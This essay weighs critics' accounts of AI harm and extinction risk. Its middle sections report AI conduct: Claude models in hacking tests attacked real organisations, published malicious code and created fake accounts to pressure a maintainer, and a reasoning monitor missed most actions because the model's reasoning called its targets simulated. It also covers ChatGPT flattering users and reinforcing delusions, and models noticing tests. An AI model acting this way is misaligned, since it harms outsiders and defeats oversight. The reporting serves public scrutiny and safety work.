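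On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and said an update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, keep its replies engaging and not worry about offending the politically correct. According to xAI, this made Grok copy extremist posts and put engagement ahead of its "core values". The company deleted the instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault.

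Hao's book came out two months before this, but it suggests she would probably see a company testing changes on a huge public audience, with nobody outside the company able to stop it. The record supports that reading, since this was Grok's second such failure in two months and came after xAI had promised reviews and constant monitoring. The failure did xAI little commercial harm. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

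Yudkowsky and Soares would probably explain this by their premise that AI is "grown, not crafted". The instructions xAI blamed were a few lines about tone that didn't mention Hitler or Jews. The model drew that material from its training. Something similar happened days later with a new model, Grok 4. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no instruction telling it to do that.

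So there is only modest evidence of weak control. Grok was told to match the tone of extremists and did roughly that, and xAI fixed the problem by removing a few sentences from its instructions. The posts were extremely hostile, but they are poor evidence of a hostile goal, because Grok did nothing beyond writing them and largely stopped once those sentences were removed.

### The suits over ChatGPT

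OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to respond to talk of suicide with sympathy and to point people towards help. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Altman in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, and that its automated systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened.

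On the day of the suit, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. In court that November, it denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid bypassing the safeguards. By then OpenAI had added parental controls.

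The same month, lawyers filed seven more suits, four over deaths by suicide and three over delusions or other psychological harm. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks of Ontario, spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. The *New York Times* found that he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times and that it kept reassuring him.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the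 states on rules for the whole industry.

The complaints quote conversations that the plaintiffs selected, so they cannot show how often such conversations happen. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was over a million people a week. But many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and the figure does not measure whether talking to it made them better or worse.

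An earlier episode is more informative about the cause of the delusions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had released the model anyway because trial users liked it. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so the update cannot explain his case. But the episode shows how training on approval can produce a chatbot that agrees with people when it shouldn't, which is dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality.

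Some critics have published explanations of these harms, and the two camps agree more here than usual. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* in June 2025 that OpenAI might have primed ChatGPT to entertain delusions by training it for engagement. He said that a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" to a corporation. Hao's book, which predates the suits, suggests a similar explanation. Doctorow wrote on his blog that September that chatbots reinforce delusions as online forums already had, by constantly confirming what people fear.

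Soares gave the other explanation, telling the *Guardian* in September 2025 that OpenAI had neither wanted nor intended ChatGPT's behaviour towards Adam Raine, and that the case was an early form of a problem that would become catastrophic in smarter systems. OpenAI's admission about long conversations supports his claim about intent, because the model sometimes didn't behave as the company had trained it to. But Soares leaves out OpenAI's decision to reward approval, and flattery is a fairly predictable result of that decision.

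OpenAI released the April update despite testers' doubts, which is good evidence of careless deployment. Whether OpenAI was careless towards Adam Raine is for a court to decide. Nothing in the case suggests that the system had a hostile goal. It directed the boy towards help over 100 times, and if it also did what his parents allege, it looks unreliable rather than steadily aimed at harming him.

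### Claude models leave the test

To protect the public, frontier companies test new models for hacking ability before release, as their safety frameworks require. In a common type of test, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026 these tests put people who had no part in them at risk.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet during such tests and entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test environment wrongly. Anthropic described the cases in September:

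- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all run by security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. This happened in four separate runs, and in the worst one the model copied users' data and deleted an account.
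- An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. In most replays it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into an outsider's machine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a separate incident in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI knew of no real-world harm, but according to Out-Law,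 it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to see what an attacker could do with the models. It then paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and was ready to resume most of those tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI, Meta and Google have also reported incidents in which their models acted against real outside systems.

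### What the replays found

In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe the real internet was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, and now thinks that Mythos 5 was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Anthropic also regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

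One experiment explains the change of mind. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from outside systems during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so for about 1% during the incident.

Anthropic and AISI also replayed the incidents with changes, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet. Models on long tasks work from summaries of what they have already done. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited such a summary just before the attack on the maintainer, as described in AISI's report on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They inserted as many as 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually said,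 when asked separately, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

Anthropic's results are a little more encouraging. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 far more likely to mention the possibility, without changing what it did. But when the latest output stated outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model stopped trying to publish the package by that route. The two results may differ because of where the information appeared. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

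This kind of reasoning also makes models harder to monitor. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

### Whether newer models are better

Both organisations then built simulated hacking tests and ran several models through them. AISI counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's broader measure also counted faking an identity or deceiving someone.

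| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | no figure |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. The problem has nearly disappeared in AISI's test, but it still occurs in almost a third of runs in Anthropic's. Anthropic's rates probably overstate how often it happens in ordinary use, because the program running the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The rate for OpenAI's models rose in AISI's test, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

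These figures are hard to interpret because models may notice when they are being tested, a problem David Robinson described after leaving OpenAI. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at spotting the test.

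The other kind of awareness can make a model look worse than it is, because attacking people and machines is less alarming if the model has correctly worked out that they are fake. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% figure is especially uncertain. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when it attacked a real person, so AISI advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

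### Carelessness, weak control or hostile goals

Willison, who belongs to neither group of critics, published the simplest explanation of the AISI incident. Testers gave hacking models open internet access and turned off their safeguards, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the models attacked real targets. Hao would probably add that the risk fell on people who had not joined the race, including a maintainer who had to fend off an attack. Bender and Hanna would probably object to calling a program "reckless", since people had connected it to the internet. The AISI case fits Hao's account of companies less neatly, because a government institute made the decision to connect the models.

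Carelessness is well established. Anthropic itself believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under the same conditions. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. Models also crossed limits when they had not been asked to hack. In simulated coding and data jobs that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to respect such limits, and could not find a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

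That is the best evidence of weak control from the three events, and Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite it for their claim that training for success produces systems that push past obstacles. Mythos 5's answers also didn't match its actions, which fits their warning that a model can know what people value without acting on it. But the large differences between models also count against their pessimism. If even part of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real, Anthropic can change this behaviour without fully understanding it.

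The evidence does not show that the models had hostile goals. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. AISI thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was probably biased towards finishing its task, though it calls its evidence for the cause indirect. Critics who warn of extinction could reply that they predicted indifference, not hatred, and that a model that deceives a stranger to complete an exercise looks indifferent to that stranger. But their argument needs an AI that keeps pursuing its own goals after the exercise ends, and nobody has observed that here. The two investigations can't rule it out either, because they rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, and both found those accounts to be an unreliable guide to what the models did.

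## Whether warnings of extinction serve the companies

In 2023 Sam Altman described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really really badly" at 25%, according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Both men sell the technology they warn about, so many industry critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. Their suspicion combines four claims:

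- Talk of extinction advertises the product, because only a very powerful machine could kill everyone.
- It draws attention away from the harm AI does now.
- It helps large companies shape regulation.
- It rests on a false view of what the systems can do.

Bender and Hanna argue most fully, in *The AI Con*, that warnings of extinction serve the companies. Adam Becker titled his *Atlantic* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", and the media scholar Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, thought the book deserved it. Cory Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). Whether a warning benefits the companies and whether it is true need separate tests, because it can be both profitable and true.

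### Fear as advertising

Bender and Hanna write that science-fiction scenarios make the people who build AI look powerful, "if not godlike". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that a technology able to destroy everyone also looks worth an enormous investment.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (May 2026) gives the best-known example. In January, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about dangers such as rogue AI and weapons of mass destruction. Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The article calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning, because a company that presents itself as the responsible one is also giving investors a reason to choose it. It also considers Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, too mild for someone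 who thinks AI might destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

The timing proves little. Newspapers had reported early in January, before the essay came out, that Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. The final valuation of $380 billion included $30 billion of new money, so without that money it was still $350 billion, and the essay doesn't seem to have raised the price. Anthropic did raise three times as much as first reported, but its revenue was growing very quickly, which is a more ordinary reason to invest.

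The New Republic doesn't treat the fear as fake, either. It argues that people who understand the danger keep going because a company that stopped would lose its staff to competitors and be sued by its investors. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and when he had no chatbot to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The companies' leaders may well believe their warnings and also profit from them.

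The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, objects that such warnings put customers off. He imagines a salesman for a microwave that cooks perfectly but also paralyses its owner and might kill everyone. Nobody would buy it. The argument is a good one about customers but weaker about investors, who might pay a great deal for a machine that replaces workers. But they would be paying for the machine's ability to do the work. The possibility that it kills everyone adds nothing to its value, and a company can advertise its abilities without mentioning that danger.

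The charge fits Yudkowsky and Soares even less well. They want governments to stop the companies' main business, and a review in Arc describes their book as an attempt to build a coalition to stop frontier AI right now. Becker's phrase "useful idiots" could still apply to them, since people can advertise a product without meaning to. Yudkowsky's part in the beginnings of DeepMind and OpenAI gives Becker some support. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, likewise argues that people who wanted to slow AI down accelerated it by insisting that AGI was close. This is the best version of the marketing claim, but it's about unintended effects and gives no reason to think the warning is false.

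The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), saying that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. He wrote after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and thought journalists had asked far too little about why anyone should believe a 27-year-old researcher. In his view, Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and now believes it. But the industry spread the story and did not invent it. Ball's own history of the idea includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company.

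Ball's argument about expertise is stronger. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, and an insider's estimate of extinction risk is not a measurement. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. If so, insiders' reassurances are less reliable too, and they serve the companies more clearly than warnings do.

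### Distraction from present harm

*The AI Con* opens with a Senate forum on AI in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" and contrast it with harm that facial recognition had already caused in Detroit. Police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because the software had wrongly matched his photograph to a thief's. They later held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar mistake.

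A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made the same complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Researchers can test whether talk of extinction distracts people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

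The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last three rows reflect their correction for this.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
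| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harms would be serious (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Only one rating of immediate harm fell, in the second study, and the larger third study did not reproduce the drop. If extinction talk distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. In the first study, people who read about extinction also became more worried about immediate harm. Across all groups in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

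These experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about Schumer's forum. A survey participant can worry more about everything at once, while a Senate meeting or a newspaper's front page has limited room. The experiments also measured people's answers just after they had read a few headlines, so they can't show how years of coverage affect research budgets or legislation. Nobody has tested those effects nearly as well.

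Extinction also seems to be a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most potential. That result may no longer hold. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, people who rarely talked about AI asked the technology journalist Merchant about extinction, he writes in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). Merchant thinks AI will not exterminate anyone, but that the fear may help the movement against big technology companies. If he is right, the warnings bring those companies unwelcome attention.

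### Regulation and lobbying

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Large companies can gain from licensing because they can pay for lawyers and tests that a start-up may be unable to afford. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it. Bender and Hanna argue more broadly, according to a review in Scroll.in, that faith in AI's powers dominates the debate and leaves the companies in control of how AI develops. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) similarly argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

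OpenAI's lobbyists mostly asked for fewer rules, which is evidence against the claim that the company was using fear to obtain them. In 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had urged European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened large companies but spared most of their smaller rivals. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws, citing mainly competition with China. Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

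This record is damaging to OpenAI because the company warned of catastrophe in public and then resisted rules meant to prevent one. Its warnings may have made it look responsible while it did so, which would support Bender and Hanna's broader claim about control. The warnings did not lead OpenAI to lobby for regulation that would shield it from competitors, which is what critics usually allege.

Anthropic fits the theory of regulatory capture better. It asked for changes to the Californian bill and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Rules on testing and disclosure would cost Anthropic less than they would cost some competitors, because it already does much of what the rules would require. But a sincere company would also lobby for the rules it thinks are right, and Anthropic's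 lobbying at least matches what it says in public. Supporting a rule that would cost it a lot would be better evidence of sincerity.

Opponents of regulation have also adopted the word "distraction". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was effectively proven wrong. Lovely points out that AI ethics critics often dismiss AGI too, but favour regulation. Still, an official who wants lighter rules would have little reason to attack talk of AGI if it served the companies' interests in Washington as well as the critics suggest.

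### What the systems can do

Bender and Hanna's other claims depend heavily on their view of the technology. If chatbots only produce plausible text, nobody needs to worry about losing control of them. Walters (2025) notes in *The ouroboros of hype*, a favourable review, that the book went to press in late 2024. In it, Bender and Hanna say that promises that AI will soon do science are largely hype, and they cite Galactica, a model that Meta trained on scientific papers. Meta took down the public demonstration in 2022 after three days, during which scientists had shared examples of the model inventing facts and citations.

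On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Erdős thought that for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than he thought possible. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model and says it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

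Other results suggest the same. Physics World reports that a language model solved an Erdős problem that people had failed to solve for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's own probabilistic approach, but the model took a different one and produced a correct proof in less than a page. According to the blog Silicon Reckoner, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales regard an AI as the legitimate author of the unit distance result.

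Mathematics is a hard test for a machine that merely sounds convincing, because experts can check every step of a proof. Language models can now produce proofs that people had looked for and missed, so AI doing science is not just hype, at least in mathematics. Even if the models only recombine what people have written, that is no longer much of a guide to their limits. Models also broke into real organisations' computers in 2026, so science fiction is no longer the only reason to worry about capable AI systems.

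Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* is more sceptical about the publicity, and notes that OpenAI was preparing to go public when it announced the proof. The announcement was probably good advertising, but the counterexample is still correct. This case shows why critics are wrong to infer that a warning is false because it helps a company.

Much of what Bender and Hanna say about AI still holds. "AI" is a vague label for very different tools, and people trust automated systems too much. A proof about points in a plane doesn't help someone whom police arrest because of a bad photograph match, and it doesn't show that a machine would harm anyone. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that after one of OpenAI's announcements, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said "We still haven't solved math" and that its Astra model wasn't building new branches of the subject.

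Doctorow's reply, which no proof can refute, is that current techniques are impressive but are not intelligent and will not lead to intelligence. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* he compares hoping to get superintelligence from a bigger chatbot to expecting a horse to give birth to a locomotive. If intelligence requires consciousness, he may be right. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on what a system can do, and a machine that isn't conscious can still prove theorems or break into a computer.

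Bender and Hanna have not changed their minds about extinction. In May 2026 they devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel on AI as an existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of corporate power, had recently hosted. They treated the panel as another stage in his "descent into doomerism".

### The deck chairs

People who fear extinction accuse industry critics of creating a distraction too. Noetel's image of deck chairs and an iceberg implies that better wages for data workers will not matter if everyone dies. By September 2026, parts of the left had moved closer to this view. In *The Nation* article *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

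The iceberg image assumes that the risk of extinction is real. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero can reasonably spend all their effort on low wages and wrongful arrests, which already hurt people, but someone who puts it at 10% can't. Much of *The AI Con*'s case for putting it near zero relied on a view of the technology that was out of date by 2026. Work on present harms is still useful if the chance is 10%, because forcing a company to disclose its wages or water use gives unions, courts and inspectors practice for making it disclose its safety tests.

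Bender and Hanna answer that people who claimed to care about humanity's future would be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, while AI companies are rushing to build ever larger models that use more energy. This is a fair criticism of Altman and Amodei, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop that rush. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, is more moderate. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks outsized attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of AI. This is a disagreement about priorities, which evidence about the risk could change.

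### One opponent for both camps

Some writers think the two camps should stop arguing about which danger is real. Doctorow, despite his scorn, regards people who fear AI as kindred spirits in the fight against corporate power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* (2026) asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future, a question that matters whether or not AI brings extinction.

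Lovely develops the idea furthest in *Obsolete*, which describes AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself" rather than as a new kind of mind. Automation has always let owners replace some workers with equipment, but owners still needed people. A machine that could do all of people's work would remove that need, and with it the bargaining power of anyone who works for a living. Lovely calls the project an "inequality engine" and adds that companies built it from humanity's collective work, taken without asking. People who feel robbed by AI and people who fear losing control of it would then be objecting to the same project.

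Lovely is also unusually willing to criticise both sides. He thinks sceptics dismiss the technology too readily, while safety researchers focus on technical fixes and neglect how competition pushes companies to do only the safety work that gives them an advantage. Even solving the alignment problem would not settle whose intentions the system served. He wants the public to decide AI's future democratically and, for now, to stop the attempt to replace human labour.

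His argument gives the two camps a common opponent, but they still disagree about what makes that opponent dangerous. A publicly owned superintelligence might satisfy someone whose main complaint is private power, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to kill everyone if its makers failed to align it. They also think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, although Arc's reviewer says they play this down in the book. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of a book by Becker, Farrell (2025) compares such hopes to the alchemists' dream of being rich and young forever. So a coalition could agree to stop the race now, but it would probably split if a company produced good evidence that its superintelligence was safe.

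## The remedies: rules for labour and data, or a halt

All of these authors want somebody to restrain the AI companies, but in different ways. The industry critics mostly want to change the terms on which companies get labour, data, land and water, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from making general AI more capable.

### Taking back data, labour and land

To build a model, a company needs data, land, energy, water and workers, and Hao thinks Silicon Valley has taught people to regard all of these as the industry's property. "We own our own data," she told Hendrix, and she makes the same claim about the rest. In her view, people can therefore refuse to supply any of them or demand something in return. Her examples include Hollywood writers who went on strike and artists who alter their pictures so that models trained on them get worse. Hao used to say that the solution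 was federal regulation, but by May 2025 she had lost faith in Washington and wanted grassroots coalitions to press companies and politicians.

According to Dessewffy, Hao wants research that companies neither fund nor control, independent evaluation of their models, public disclosure of training data, stronger unions, and more protection for data workers and creators. Dessewffy considers these proposals more a moral compass than a programme, because the companies own most of the computing power that independent researchers would need.

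According to a student's account of her visit to the University of Michigan (Ford School, *Karen Hao inspires community empowerment in the face of the AI empire*, 2025), Hao proposed a more practical remedy, an international agreement on AI's resources and workers modelled on the Bangladesh Accord. Clothing brands and unions signed that accord in 2013, after a factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Under the legally binding agreement, independent inspectors visited factories, and brands had to drop suppliers that refused to make repairs.

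An equivalent for data work would address the competition between contractors that *Feeding the Machine* blames for low pay. If OpenAI, Meta and Google all had to provide the same minimum pay and counselling wherever the work was done, they would save much less by leaving Nairobi.

Hao also wants AI systems that are built for one task. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand with decades of recordings in a language that colonial policy nearly wiped out. Few advanced speakers had time to transcribe them, so the station built its own speech-recognition tool. It consulted the community throughout and refused to give the recordings to big technology companies. Hao told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that such single-task systems need very little energy. Their makers also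 choose the data carefully, so nobody has to read thousands of descriptions of abuse.

The case for small systems is convincing for transcription or balancing a power grid. But a speech recogniser can't write software or prove theorems, and customers pay for models that can. Small systems will probably exist alongside large ones unless somebody stops companies from building the large ones. Hao came close to asking for that on Democracy Now!, where she called for guardrails to prevent companies from continuing to develop technology that automates people's work.

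### Refusal and bargaining

Bender and Hanna want people to refuse AI products more often. In *Taking on the AI Con*, Hendrix (2025) records Bender's questions for anyone deciding whether to adopt one. Bender first asks what goes in, what comes out, and whether the input contains enough information to produce the output. A recording contains enough to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face cannot show whether someone is a criminal. If the product passes that test, Bender wants the buyer to ask whose labour went into it, how the seller evaluated it, and what people can do if it harms them. She thinks a missing answer is a strong reason to say no. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna also recommend regulation, labour contracts and frequent ridicule.

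Those questions are useful to buyers, but bargaining can help workers whose employers have already bought the product. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days, partly because studios could have used a chatbot to draft a script and then paid a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from making writers use AI and requires studios to disclose any AI-written material they give writers. Hanna mentions similar clauses at several news publishers, but she concedes that few American workers belong to a union and that data workers find it very hard to organise across borders.

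In *Feeding the Machine*, Muldoon, Graham and Cant want unions that connect workers along the supply chain, and laws that make the company at the top responsible for conditions at its contractors. The European Union adopted a general law of this kind in 2024, but has since narrowed and delayed it.

Doctorow cares most about who controls the machine. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, repeats his example of his car's lane-drift warning, which he likes and can switch off. By contrast, an Amazon delivery driver has to sign into at least nine apps and accept constant scoring by AI tools. Doctorow wants workers to have sectoral bargaining, in which a union negotiates with a whole industry at once, as Hollywood's writers do. He also hopes to deflate the investment boom by attacking the claim that a chatbot can do people's jobs, though that plan gets weaker as chatbots get better at those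 jobs.

Lovely goes further than any of them. In September 2026 he published a *Guardian* article headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the next step, though largely because of his concern about labour and power.

### How the halt would work

Yudkowsky and Soares's website includes a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They admit that they are not experts in international law and call many of the treaty's numbers guesses. The plan relies on counting chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make.

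The treaty would measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. It would cover any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, whether the chips share a building or work together over a network. The book suggested a limit of eight. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find every group the treaty covers, register it and move it into a facility open to inspectors.

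The treaty would also limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. The last column of the table gives the calculated time each run would take on 16 H100s working at half their peak speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report; inspectors may monitor or pause it | 15 days to 4 years |
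| Over 10²⁴ operations | Ban | Over 4 years |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Ban | Over 5 months |

Somebody hiding just under the chip limit would need about four years to reach the number of operations the main ban covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by Yudkowsky's institute, describes a fuller version of the plan. The paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban allows. Companies could keep running such models but could not train successors on that scale.

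A new International Superintelligence Agency would inspect the registered sites. It could station people there, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If the agency could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. If it suspected a hidden site, a majority of its 15-member council could order an inspection, and the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the seats. Scher and colleagues would instead begin with a council of the United States and China and add other countries as needed.

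Members would generally not sell AI chips to a state that refused to join. If credible evidence showed that such a state was working towards superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy the data centre by military force. That member would have to explain its actions publicly, stop when the threat ended, and not annex territory. A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

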